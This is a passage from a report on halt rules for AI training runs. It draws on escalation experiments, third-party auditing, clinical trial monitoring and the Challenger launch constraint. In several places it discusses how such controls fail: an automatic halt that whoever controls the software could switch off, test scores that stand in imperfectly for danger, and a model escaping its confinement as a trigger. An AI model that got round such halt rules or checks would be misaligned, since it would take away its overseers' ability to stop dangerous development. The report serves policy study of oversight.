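Incentives could produce the same behaviour in people who judge the risks accurately. An engineer may think the project will go ahead whether or not he takes part, and that by staying he at least gets a large salary and interesting work. Companies also have a financial incentive to take risks, since a company loses no more money if the world ends than if it goes bankrupt. A firm could therefore take risks that most of its employees dislike, even if it had not selected optimists, because it can replace anyone who refuses.

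Leaders more often talk about their rivals. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that by late July 2026 the heads of American AI companies were coming to agree that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that none of them could risk slowing down alone. Musk has said he came to see that advanced AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. *Making Sense of the Death Race* casts doubt on some of these explanations, because AI researchers who now say that China would otherwise get there first gave different reasons when OpenAI began. A leader who continues only because of rivals should want a rule that binds every company, and should slow down when her own company is well ahead. Signing "Pacing the Frontier" is consistent with wanting such a rule, but it required little of the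 signatories. Slowing down while ahead would be stronger evidence, because it would cost the company money.

The mix of beliefs may differ between companies. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are locked in a race, as the International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If he is right, a trigger that made the danger obvious might change minds at OpenAI, but people at Anthropic already believe in the danger and would probably stop only if they expected their competitors to stop too. He also said that executives use moderate language in public and express fear in private. If so, some leaders' public estimates of the danger are lower than their real ones, and outsiders who rely on those statements will overestimate the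 leaders' optimism.

### What no study has measured

No study has compared the risk estimates of staff whom AI companies promoted with those of staff who left. Nor has anyone measured how the people who decide on training and release differ from their colleagues, or whether new employees become less worried after they join. The last question matters because recruiting more widely could help a company that hires optimists, but it would not help for long if worried recruits became less worried once they had shares and a deadline.

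A study could separate these effects by following the same people over time. An independent body would question applicants confidentially before they joined or turned the job down, then repeat the questions every year, including after people resigned. It would also record who gained authority over training and release decisions. If those people were already less worried than their colleagues when they joined, that would point to selection. If they started with the same views as their colleagues and became less worried as they rose, that would point to persuasion or pressure from the job.

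The questions would have to name one event and one period, to avoid the confusion in the table above, and ask separately about the respondent's own company, its rivals and the next model. Some could match the questions in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of outside experts about catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity. A smaller group of outsiders would also need to see the company's confidential material, and some questions should be ones whose answers will be known within months, to show which group predicts better.

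If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is plausible given how widely researchers disagree, detecting a 5-point difference between deciders and other staff would take about 250 people in each group (for an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level). No AI company has 250 people who can decide whether to stop a training run. Detecting a 14-point difference, the size of the leaders' error in the invented example, would take only about 32 people per group. Several companies together could supply that many, but they would have to agree to take part, and a company that suspected a difference might decline.

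## Experiments on stopping: fixed rules, new deciders and outside checkers

Nobody can observe the same AI company both with and without a halt rule, so surveys and resignations provide little evidence of whether the rule would change what the company does. Experimenters can come closer to that comparison by giving similar people the same failing project, varying the rule or the person deciding, and counting how many stop. Most of these experiments concern ordinary business decisions, such as whether to withdraw a new product.

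### Responsibility for the first decision

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive allocating research money at a company with two divisions. Half the students chose one division to receive $10 million, while the other half read that another executive had made that choice. All the students then read how both divisions had done over the following years and split a further $20 million between the divisions.

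Students who had picked a division and then learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million on average. The average was about $8 million to $9 million when the division had done well or when someone else had picked it. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people keep investing in a failing choice to show themselves and others that it was sound. If he was right, the executive who approved a training run is a poor choice to decide whether to halt it.

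But the students may have chosen sensibly. Staw did not tell them what another million dollars would earn in either division, and a struggling division may need the money most. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, cite several researchers who raised this objection to most escalation experiments.

People can also stop too soon. In *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, Heath (1995) described cases in which people wrongly cut their investment because of what they had already spent. He proposed that people set a mental budget for each kind of expense and track their spending against it. Such a budget works like a halt rule that people write for themselves and then obey too strictly. It is probably easy to obey because money is easy to count, whereas the danger of an AI model depends on its capabilities, which are much harder to measure.

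Later research mostly supported Staw. According to *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021), Sleesman and colleagues (2012) conducted a meta-analysis of escalation studies and concluded that self-justification was a powerful cause. They also found that undergraduates, graduate students and working professionals were about equally prone to escalation, which is useful because many of the experiments described here used students.

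### Five remedies tested on executives

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested ways to reduce escalation in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*. Senior executives had to decide whether to keep or withdraw a failing new product. The case had a right answer. When the researchers gave 20 academic experts the financial information for this decision, all 20 chose to withdraw the product. Among the executives, between 45% and 100% kept it, depending on the condition. In the control group, the benchmark, 14 of 41 (34%) kept it.

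The researchers then tried five decision aids. Neither giving executives better information nor asking them at launch to write their own stopping rule helped much. The two most effective aids were committing executives at launch to a predetermined stopping rule and having a new person make the later decision. The new decider did slightly better than the predetermined rule, but no aid brought the continuation rate down to the control group's level. If the range of 45% to 100% covers all five aids, the gap was at least 11 percentage points even with the best one.

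The weak result for self-written rules is the most worrying one for AI companies, because they mostly write their own. The likely explanations are that executives who expected the product to succeed wrote lenient rules, as the leaders did in the earlier invented example, or that they wrote reasonable rules and then didn't follow them. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that some executives did ignore the rules they had stated.

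The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the trigger is too lenient, someone less optimistic should write it. If the trigger is sound but the decider ignores it, a company could keep its own rule and give someone else the power to order the halt. The ranking of the five aids fits both explanations. An imposed rule could help in either case, because an executive cannot adjust it to suit her own forecast, and to break it she would have to defy someone else as well as change her mind.

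In the experiment, an imposed rule also had an advantage that it would lack at an AI company. The researchers had designed the case, so they knew that the product should be dropped and could choose a rule that required this. An outsider who writes a trigger for an AI model does not know at what score the model becomes dangerous. The experiment shows that people follow a good imposed rule more often than their own, but it provides no evidence that outsiders write good rules.

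Companies often respond to a worrying result by promising more tests. A halt rule does need good tests, but these executives already had enough information to see that they should stop, and more information did little to change their decisions.

Simonson and Staw (1992) tried to make stopping less embarrassing. They reasoned that people would give up a failing project more readily if its failure did not reflect on their ability, or if their decision stayed confidential. According to Liang, they found that reducing the need for self-justification was very effective, and that a stopping rule was effective too. The stopping-rule result is more encouraging than the one about self-written rules, but the effect of a minimum target can depend on who chooses it and how firmly people feel bound by it.

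A company could reduce the embarrassment by treating a justified halt as good work. Biyalogorsky and colleagues mention a former chief executive of Eastman Kodak who counted a product team as successful when it rightly abandoned an idea, and called such a project "the world's fastest failure". An AI company could promise that a halt would not hurt anyone's pay or promotion. This would make a halt easier to order, but it would not help a team that misread the test and saw no reason to stop.

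### Misreading bad news

Confident people, such as the team in the earlier example whose safeguards failed a test, can have good reason to discount one bad result. Biyalogorsky and colleagues examined whether people discount bad news more than their earlier confidence justifies.

The 142 participants, about two thirds of them business students and the rest mid-level managers, read about the Quality Valve Company, which was considering a $2.5 million investment to launch an improved emissions valve for trucks. In a report, an analyst predicted a profit and estimated how much each of three factors mattered to it: the product's market share (70%), the main competitor's response (22%) and market growth (8%).

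Some participants decided for themselves whether to launch, and learned that a success would probably speed their promotion to senior management. The others gave their opinions anonymously and left the decision to their boss. They then read that they had spent the next two years on an unrelated project.

Everyone who continued to the second part then saw the results after two years. The market had grown faster than expected, but a production problem that nobody could correct had kept the valve's share far too low. They also read that the sales and research staff were very happy with the launch. The analyst now expected the product to earn much less than the company could get for certain by selling the equipment. The researchers left out 12 people who had rejected the launch or whose forecasts implied that they would have. Of the remaining 130 people, 68 (52%) continued with the product.

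Optimism affected participants' reading of the evidence in three ways. First, those who began with a higher opinion of the whole project rated the new figures for market share and market growth more favourably, even after the researchers controlled for participants' earlier expectations of each factor. The researchers found no such effect for the competitor's response, about which participants had received no news.

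Second, participants changed their minds about which factors mattered. For each point their rating of a factor rose or fell on a nine-point scale, the weight they gave it moved in the same direction by about 2.2 points out of 100, although they had received no new information about the weights. An AI team could do the same. If a model did alarmingly well on a hacking test and reassuringly badly on a biology test, the team could decide that the biology test had always been more informative.

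Third, they counted their original optimism twice. Suppose a manager first values a project at 80 out of 100, and equally reliable new evidence puts it at 40. She should now value it at 60. If she then averages that 60 with her original 80 because she still remembers the project as a good one, she gets 70. If the cut-off is 65, she would keep a project she should have stopped, even though she had accepted the bad news and thought she had allowed for it.

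Participants who had made the launch decision themselves continued more often than those who had not, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for each person's current beliefs about the product. They concluded that a favourable initial view is enough to lead people to escalate, even if someone else made the first decision. If so, a new decider who already shared the team's optimism would be of little use.

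The safest reading of the data is a weaker version of that conclusion: prior belief matters, and personal responsibility may matter too. Among people with the same beliefs, the estimated odds of continuing were about 2.2 times as high for those who had made the launch decision. A difference of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but an experiment with about 130 people could easily have missed a real effect. Everyone in the low-involvement group had also studied the case and given an opinion on it, so they were not complete newcomers.

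Novelty seems to strengthen the prior belief. Schmidt and Calantone (1998), in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, took managers through the stages of an imaginary development project. Some were given a highly innovative product, and others a slightly smaller and cheaper version of an existing one. Both groups saw the same performance figures, which fell further below target at each stage. Managers with the innovative product were more optimistic about its chances, felt more committed to it and were more likely to continue, often all the way to market.

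Some of that may be sensible, because forecasts for an unfamiliar product are less reliable and a bad one deserves less weight, but so does a good one. Advanced AI is a very unfamiliar product, so its developers would have a good reason to doubt a bad test result and a strong temptation to doubt it too much.

### New deciders and near misses

Replacing the decider was the most effective remedy in the 1997 experiment, and it has some support from outside the laboratory. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite research on commercial lending by McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in which changing the decision maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2016) questioned how general the remedy is. They studied real options, which are investments that let a firm decide later whether to go further. A training run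 with scheduled tests has a similar structure.

A new decider may also do worse when given a rule to apply. Liang gave a version of the Quality Valve case to 128 business students. Some had launched and managed the valve, and the others took over the decision after two years. Half of each group read that the valve's market share had to be at least 25%. Everyone then learned that the share had slipped to 23.75%, just below this minimum. In a second version, with 129 other students, the minimum was 10% and the share was 9.5%. The instructions in that version said that the project should end if it missed the minimum.

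The table gives the percentage who continued anyway.

| Who decided | Minimum 25%, share 23.75% | Share 23.75%, no minimum | Minimum 10%, share 9.5% | Share 9.5%, no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person who launched the product | 77% | 67% | 65% | 60% |
| A new decider | 69% | 35% | 56% | 25% |

Without a rule, new deciders were much more likely to stop than the people who had launched the product, as in the earlier experiment. When there was a rule and the product had narrowly failed it, most of that gap disappeared. New deciders were about twice as likely to continue as they were without the rule, even though the rule required stopping. The rule made no statistically significant difference to the people who had launched the product, most of whom continued either way.

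The second version deserves less weight because its percentages and test statistics fit a total of 94 participants, although 121 should have remained after Liang removed those who had chosen not to launch. The first version does not have this problem, and its results show the same pattern.

Liang's explanation is that the minimum became a goal in itself. Students who had one judged the results less harshly and thought the objective more attainable, presumably because 23.75% looks close to 25%. A simpler possibility is that the new deciders took the minimum as information. Someone who knows nothing about valves learns from the rule that the company would accept a 25% share, and may reasonably infer that 23.75% is not a disaster. Either way, the rule gave people a standard lower than the original forecast by which to judge the results.

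The same could happen with a trigger for an AI model. If the limit is 10 tasks and the model completes 11, the decider may think the model is barely over the limit and needs only a small adjustment. She might worry more about a score of 11 if there were no limit. But all the students were free to disregard the rule, and Liang tested only near misses. A trigger is less likely to backfire if the decider only has to confirm that the model reached the score, and if the consequence is the same however far the score is over the limit.

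Being close to finishing a project has a similar effect. Boehne and Paese (2000) describe experiments by Garland and Conlon (1998) that separately varied how much money people had spent and how close they were to finishing. People were much more willing to continue when the project was almost complete, while the money already spent had practically no effect. Garland and Conlon suggested that finishing gradually becomes more important than the original purpose, such as making a profit.

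In the hypothetical halt rule at the start of this report, the model reached a score of 11 after five months of training, with three weeks to go. On this evidence, the three weeks left are a bigger obstacle to stopping than the five months already spent. Finishing can also be rational, because the remaining cost is small and a complete model is worth far more than an incomplete one. A company could therefore make its rule easier to obey by scheduling the most demanding tests early, although early tests may miss abilities that appear only near the end.

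### Stops that need no decision

If people ignore their own rules when the time comes, one solution is to automate the last step. *The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect* (Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy, 2017) tested this with investors in a laboratory market. The disposition effect is the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and hold on to those that have lost it. Some participants could set a price at which the computer would sell an asset for them. Others could also set a price, but received only a reminder when the market reached it.

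Automatic selling reduced the disposition effect, mainly because people sold more of their losing assets. Reminders had no clear effect. Both groups had written their own limits, which suggests that a self-written rule can work when it is carried out automatically. The executives in the 1997 experiment had to apply their rules themselves, and that may be why the rules helped so little.

A company could automate part of a halt in the same way, by programming its computers to suspend a training run when a test score passes the limit. The engineers would then need a reason to restart the run, whereas under an ordinary rule someone needs a reason to stop it. But unlike an asset's single, public market price, a test score depends on which tasks the company chose and how hard it tried to get the model to complete them. An automatic halt protects the order to stop from optimism, but people can be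 just as optimistic as before when they write the trigger and interpret the evidence. Whoever controls the software may also be able to switch the halt off.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The remedies so far are for people who misjudge a project, and they would not help if the person reporting the evidence had a reason to misreport it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) studied that problem in a field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

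The state required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer. Auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, even where the true pollution was well above it.

The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator for two years and changed the audit system for about half of 473 plants. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some plants without warning the auditors. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants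 reduced theirs the most.

This is stronger evidence than a classroom case because the auditors had money at stake and the pollution was real. It also shows that outside checkers can be unreliable even when their only job is to measure something. An evaluator that depends on AI developers for its next contract has a similar reason to be lenient when it tests their models. A later section examines how independent existing evaluators are.

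The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much central payment would achieve alone. The repeat measurements may have been essential, because they gave auditors reason to expect that someone would catch a false reading. An AI equivalent would be a second team that repeated a sample of the tests on the same model. This would be harder than checking pollution, where a technician can measure the same chimney again. The second team would need the same access as the first, and the two might still disagree honestly about how many attempts to give the model or which tools to let it use.

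The regulator could also punish plants that broke the limit. If nobody had been able to act on the reports, the plants would have had less reason to clean up. An honest evaluator helps people read the evidence more accurately, but someone must still have the authority to order a halt and be willing to use it.

### How AI companies differ from the experiments

In the product experiments, the company could expect to make more by selling the valve's equipment than by keeping the product, so a manager who overcame her optimism had a financial reason to withdraw it. When an AI halt rule is triggered, the company usually has a financial reason to continue. A model that can break into computer systems without help, for example, is probably also a very good programmer, so the result that triggers the halt may also show that the model could be very profitable. Even a decider with no optimism bias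 might want to continue, because the company would receive the profits while other people bore most of the risk. The experiments therefore probably overestimate what a rule or a new decider could achieve without some outside authority.

The managers in the valve case also received unusually clear evidence. An analyst had worked out the expected value of both options, and they were told outright that nobody could fix the production problem. About half the participants still continued. AI test results are more open to dispute, which leaves more room for the distortions that Biyalogorsky and colleagues found.

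Competition played a smaller part in these experiments. The Quality Valve Company had a rival that might bring out a better product, but withdrawing the valve would not have let that rival do something dangerous. The head of an AI company may sincerely believe that a halt would give the lead to a more reckless developer. None of the experiments gave participants that reason to continue, so they don't show whether people who had it would still follow a halt rule.

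Most participants also decided alone, in under an hour, about imaginary money. At an AI company the decision would involve colleagues, shares and years of work, which could make escalation worse. But a company also has a board, lawyers and possibly worried staff who might insist on the rule, while a student answering a questionnaire alone has no one to do so. Biyalogorsky and colleagues called for research on teams and whole organisations for this reason.

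Finally, stopping was permanent in these experiments. Participants who withdrew the valve sold the equipment, and investors who sold an asset realized their loss. A halt in AI development is usually temporary. None of the experiments tested whether people who have stopped a project wait for the evidence they said they would need before restarting it, or change the rule in the meantime.

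## Halt rules in medicine, spaceflight and public projects

Doctors and engineers have used halt rules in life-or-death decisions for decades, and some have had to restart what they stopped. Their record is mixed. Organisers of medical trials nearly always follow the advice of the outside experts who monitor the results, but NASA waived a halt rule six times in a row before it lost the space shuttle Challenger. The British government responds to optimism in public projects differently, by adjusting the estimate and letting the work go ahead.

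### Who watches a clinical trial

A clinical trial randomly assigns patients to a treatment or to an alternative, often a placebo. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. A small group of experts, called a data monitoring committee, therefore checks the unblinded results at intervals during the trial, in case the treatment is killing people. The committee advises the sponsor (the company or public body responsible for the trial) whether to continue, change or stop it.

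A clinical trial's data monitoring committee has limited formal power. The sponsor sets it up, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires one only for emergency research without informed consent, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *FDA releases guidance on data monitoring committees for clinical trial management* (2024). The sponsor also makes the final decision to end a trial, according to the National Law Review. A public-private partnership that studied the committees defined them as advisers in *Recommendations for data monitoring committees from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative* (2017).

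Committee members who answered the partnership's survey reported that sponsors almost always accepted their recommendations. These self-reports give no exact rate and leave out any cases where a committee softened its advice because it expected an argument. Only 6 of 72 members had received formal training for the work, so training is unlikely to explain why sponsors follow their advice.

A better explanation is that ignoring a monitoring committee is awkward. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* sets out the rules for a trial in patients whose bowel cancer has spread within the abdomen. The trial's steering committee makes the final decision, but it must send the monitoring committee's reports to an ethics committee and disclose when it does not follow the advice. The FDA similarly advises sponsors to tell it about every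 recommendation a monitoring committee makes on a product's safety. Sponsors also have a commercial reason to follow the committee's advice, since a drug that harms patients is hard to sell.

Some trials go further and hide the evidence from the people in charge. *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)* describes a trial of stopping antibiotics for patients with viral airway infections. Three experts from other hospitals or departments review the results after 40, 100 and 200 patients. The steering committee learns only whether they recommend continuing, so it cannot explain away bad results.

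A committee's title does not guarantee any of this. *A Smart Service System for Spatial Intelligence and Onboard Navigation* describes a trial of a navigation aid for people with impaired vision, in which the "data monitoring committee" consists of the trial's own investigators. The principal investigator, who has ultimate authority over the research, chairs it. The committee is therefore not independent, though that may be good enough for a device unlikely to hurt anyone.

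### How a stopping boundary works

Looking at a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive. Researchers divide the difference between the two groups by its standard error to get a number called z. If the treatment does nothing, z will still fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 in 5% of trials by chance, so a researcher who looks once and uses that range has a 5% chance of a false positive.

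Now suppose she looks five times, after each fifth of the data comes in, and stops as soon as z is outside the range. The looks are correlated because each includes all the earlier data, so her chance of a false positive is lower than the 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) that five independent looks would give. The correlation between z at look j and at a later look k is √(j/k), or 0.71 for the first two. The chance of a false positive is therefore 8.3% after two looks, 10.7% after three, 12.6% after four and 14.2% after five. Simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* showed the same pattern, with rates above 8% for two looks and above 11% for four.

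The O'Brien-Fleming boundary brings the total false-positive rate back to 5% by requiring much stronger evidence at early looks. With five equally spaced looks at the data, the critical value at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k).

| Look | Share of the data | Critical z | How often a useless treatment would exceed it at that look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
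| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains that O'Brien and Fleming proposed stopping when the accumulated difference between the groups passes a fixed amount, which is where the square root comes from. To stop the trial at the first look, a fifth of the patients must have produced as large a total difference as the whole trial would need at the end.

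Researchers can choose other boundaries. Pocock's uses the same threshold at every look, a p-value of about 0.016 when there are five, while Peto's requires p < 0.001 at the first four and p < 0.05 at the last, according to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*. Researchers have to specify their choice before the trial starts. The protection requires only a slightly larger sample. In the A/B testing simulations, adding one early look with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries raised the maximum sample from 500 to at most 519.

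A boundary that requires strong evidence to stop a trial early mainly restrains enthusiasm. Researchers who see a good result after a fifth of the data may want to announce a success, and the boundary makes them wait. Optimists at an AI company want to carry on, and a danger trigger that required equally strong evidence early on would let them. Trials can set a simpler limit for harm that requires less evidence. The bowel cancer trial stops after its first 80 patients if the rate of major complications is at least 20% higher in the experimental group.

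Repeated testing can cause an AI halt rule to stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Under the invented rule at the start of this report, the company would run about a dozen tests in one training run. If a harmless model had a 5% chance of reaching the trigger by luck on each test, and the tests were independent, it would reach the trigger at least once in nearly half of all runs. After a few false alarms, people would want to raise the trigger. If the company instead repeated a test until the model passed, a dangerous model with a 5% chance of passing each time would have a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. Fixing the number of attempts in advance prevents this, much as a stopping boundary does in a trial.

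### The arrhythmia trial

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which sometimes develop into a fatal rhythm disturbance. Doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, expecting this to save lives. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* notes that they had no verified evidence that it did.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested the assumption. Its investigators gave 755 patients one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, and gave 743 a placebo. They stopped this comparison in 1989, after following patients for ten months on average. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the risk of death from arrhythmia was 3.6 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, and the risk of death from any cause 2.5 times as high. The z-values calculated from the published confidence intervals are about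 3.3 for arrhythmic deaths and 3.5 for all deaths. Under the five-look boundary above, used here only as an illustration, either value would have been enough to stop at the second look but not at the first.

The drugs did suppress the extra heartbeats, so the measure doctors were watching improved while more of their patients died. No single doctor was likely to notice, because people who have had a heart attack sometimes die suddenly anyway, and a doctor who lost a patient could reasonably blame the disease. Finding out how many deaths the drugs had added required a comparison with a randomly chosen group of patients who didn't take them.

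Financial interests may have contributed, along with mistaken belief. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts the philosopher Holman's argument that the drug industry's financial interests had heavily biased this field. If he is right, people selling the drugs had encouraged the doctors' optimism. The trial worked either way, because comparing deaths on the drugs with deaths on a placebo does not depend on why anyone expected the drugs to help.

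The investigators then dropped the two drugs, revised the protocol and continued with another drug, ethmozine. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that this second trial also ended early, in 1992, because more patients were dying on ethmozine than on placebo. The investigators still had some of their original hope, but they discovered the second mistake because they had kept the placebo group. An AI company that resumes training after a halt could likewise keep running the test that triggered the halt.

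People can also generalize too far from a halt. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later avoided flecainide in patients with heart conditions that the trial had never studied.

### Challenger's launch constraint

Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed. Two rubber O-rings were meant to seal each joint. Later that year, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described how NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, and Morton Thiokol, which built them, had come to accept damage to these rings.

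Neither organisation had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When a ring came back eroded from the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they began to treat some erosion as acceptable. By 1984 Marshall was arguing that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and that a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test, which left a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup ring held, but it was eroded too.

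In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle that July. By Marshall's definition, a constraint applied until someone resolved the problem or there was "sufficient rationale" to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. This was a halt rule with a trigger, a decider and a resume condition. But an argument could satisfy the resume condition without a repair, and Mulloy had the authority to judge the argument. He waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

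He told the Commission that a launch constraint required managers to present the data at the review before each flight. Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, understood it to mean that a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed the problem was under control. Russell had not known this constraint existed, although Thiokol's letters cited the record that contained it. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report constraints to the shuttle programme's managers, who apparently never heard of this one.

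The constraint was also too narrow. It covered the nozzle joint but not the joints between the booster's segments, one of which later failed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that the nozzle result had shown Marshall's erosion analysis to be wrong for that joint. The similar analysis for the other joints should therefore have been suspect.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems, although nobody had fixed them. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error. As a result, the launch constraint did not come up in the flight review.

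Each waiver had preceded a safe flight, which made the next waiver easier to grant. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette. The safe flights were weak evidence that the risk was low. Six safe flights would happen 94% of the time if the chance of disaster on each flight was 1 in 100, and 74% of the time if it was 1 in 20. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should have been only 56% confident in the lower one after six safe flights.

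### The night before the launch

The forecast for launch morning was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers worried that cold would stiffen the O-rings and recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation. Mulloy objected that there was no launch limit for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch.

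Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. A senior executive asked Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The managers recommended launching, although two engineers had objected throughout. Lund later testified that he normally had to show that the rocket was ready, but that evening he was trying to prove that it would fail, and he could not. The Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself to accommodate a major customer, which suggests commercial pressure more than optimism.

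The managers had better evidence than they realised. They had compared the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage and found no pattern, but they had left out the undamaged flights. All 4 flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. The Commission made this comparison after the accident, which makes the evidence look a little stronger than it was, but the managers could have made the same comparison that evening.

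It is unclear whether a written temperature limit would have stopped the launch. Gene Thomas, the launch director, said that with the engineers' information he would not have launched below 53°F, but he said this after the disaster, and the launch constraint was a written rule too. The handling of another risk that night is better evidence, because a written criterion got it to a more senior person even though the criterion was only advisory. The sea where ships were due to recover the boosters was too rough under that criterion, so Mulloy told Arnold Aldrich, the programme's manager in Houston, who decided to go ahead. Mulloy did not mention the argument about the O-rings in the same call, because no criterion covered it and he considered the matter resolved.

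### Correcting the estimate

A government that halted every building project with overoptimistic estimates would build very little. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, therefore tells officials to assume that their estimates are too favourable. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance* on optimism bias advises them to adjust a project's expected costs, benefits and duration using data from past or similar projects. For officials who lack good data of their own, it provides standard percentages, called uplifts, for broad types of project. These came from a study of past overruns by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald (2002).

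Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects and wrote guidance on optimism bias in British transport planning, is the best-known advocate of a more exact method called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar finished projects, lists how far each one overran, and decides how much risk of an overrun to accept. Suppose ten past railways exceeded their estimates by 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70 and 110%. If a new railway is estimated at £100 million, a budget of £150 million would cover the percentage overrun of eight of those ten. The planners do not have to identify what will go wrong with their own railway or admit to being optimistic. The method resembles Smith and Winkler's remedy of moving each estimate towards the average for its kind.

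Planners can reintroduce optimism when they choose which projects to compare with their own. The Treasury also asks officials to adjust for a project's unique characteristics, and most planners can find reasons to believe their project is unusually well run.

It is hard to tell whether uplifts have made forecasts more accurate. Suppose a project estimated at £100 million would have cost £140 million without an uplift, an overrun of 40%. With an uplift, its budget is £140 million, but the builders know the money is there and the final cost rises to £160 million. The recorded overrun falls to 14% although the project has become more expensive. A fair test would compare the original estimates, adjusted budgets and final costs of similar projects from before and after the change, and few studies come close. Nearly two decades after Mott MacDonald's study, the British transport department was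 still funding research into how large its uplifts should be. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) assessed that research.

An AI company has no past catastrophes to count, but it could use this method for more routine forecasts that affect a halt. If the managers in the invented example say their security work will be ready in three weeks, someone could look up how late the company's last ten security projects were. If eight took more than twice as long as planned, the managers should not rely on the three-week estimate to let the training run finish.

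### Which conditions AI development meets

Four conditions seem to explain why monitoring committees' recommendations are usually followed and why the launch constraint failed. The table also includes the Treasury's uplifts, although they do not stop anything.

| Condition | Clinical trials | Shuttle launch constraint | Treasury uplifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | Deaths or complications in comparable groups | Depth of erosion, but managers kept moving the limit | Final cost and completion date |
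| Blinded data | Often | No | No |
| Decider without a stake | Independent advisers, though the sponsor decides | No, the project's manager decided | Officials apply percentages that others set |
| Cost to waiving | An ethics committee or regulator may hear of it | None, and senior managers did not know | Officials need better evidence of their own |

AI development only partly meets the first condition. A company can measure what its model does in a test, but the score is a stand-in for the danger, as the extra heartbeats were for the risk of death. A safeguard may make a model refuse more of the test questions without making a real attack any less likely. There is also no placebo group, because nobody can compare the same world with and without the model. Some AI triggers, such as a model breaking out of the computer system that confines it, are closer to the harm itself. Even exact measurement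 would not be enough, since NASA measured the erosion to a thousandth of an inch and launched anyway.

Blinding is possible and would take fairly few resources. A small testing group could see the scores and tell the managers of the training run only to continue or stop, as in the antibiotics trial. That would prevent the argument about whether an 11 is really a 9. Engineers need test results to improve a model, so the company could let them see most of the tasks and keep a separate set for the trigger. The engineers might still guess the result from the model's other scores. Blinding in a trial is more complete, because the doctors usually do not know which patients are getting the drug.

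The person who can halt an AI training run usually works for the company doing the training and so has a stake in the decision, just as Mulloy worked for the organisation that wanted to launch. Laboratory findings also suggest that someone new would make a better decision about stopping than the person who started the project. But clinical trials suggest that a company might keep the final decision and still stop when it should, provided that independent people advise it and it cannot quietly ignore them.

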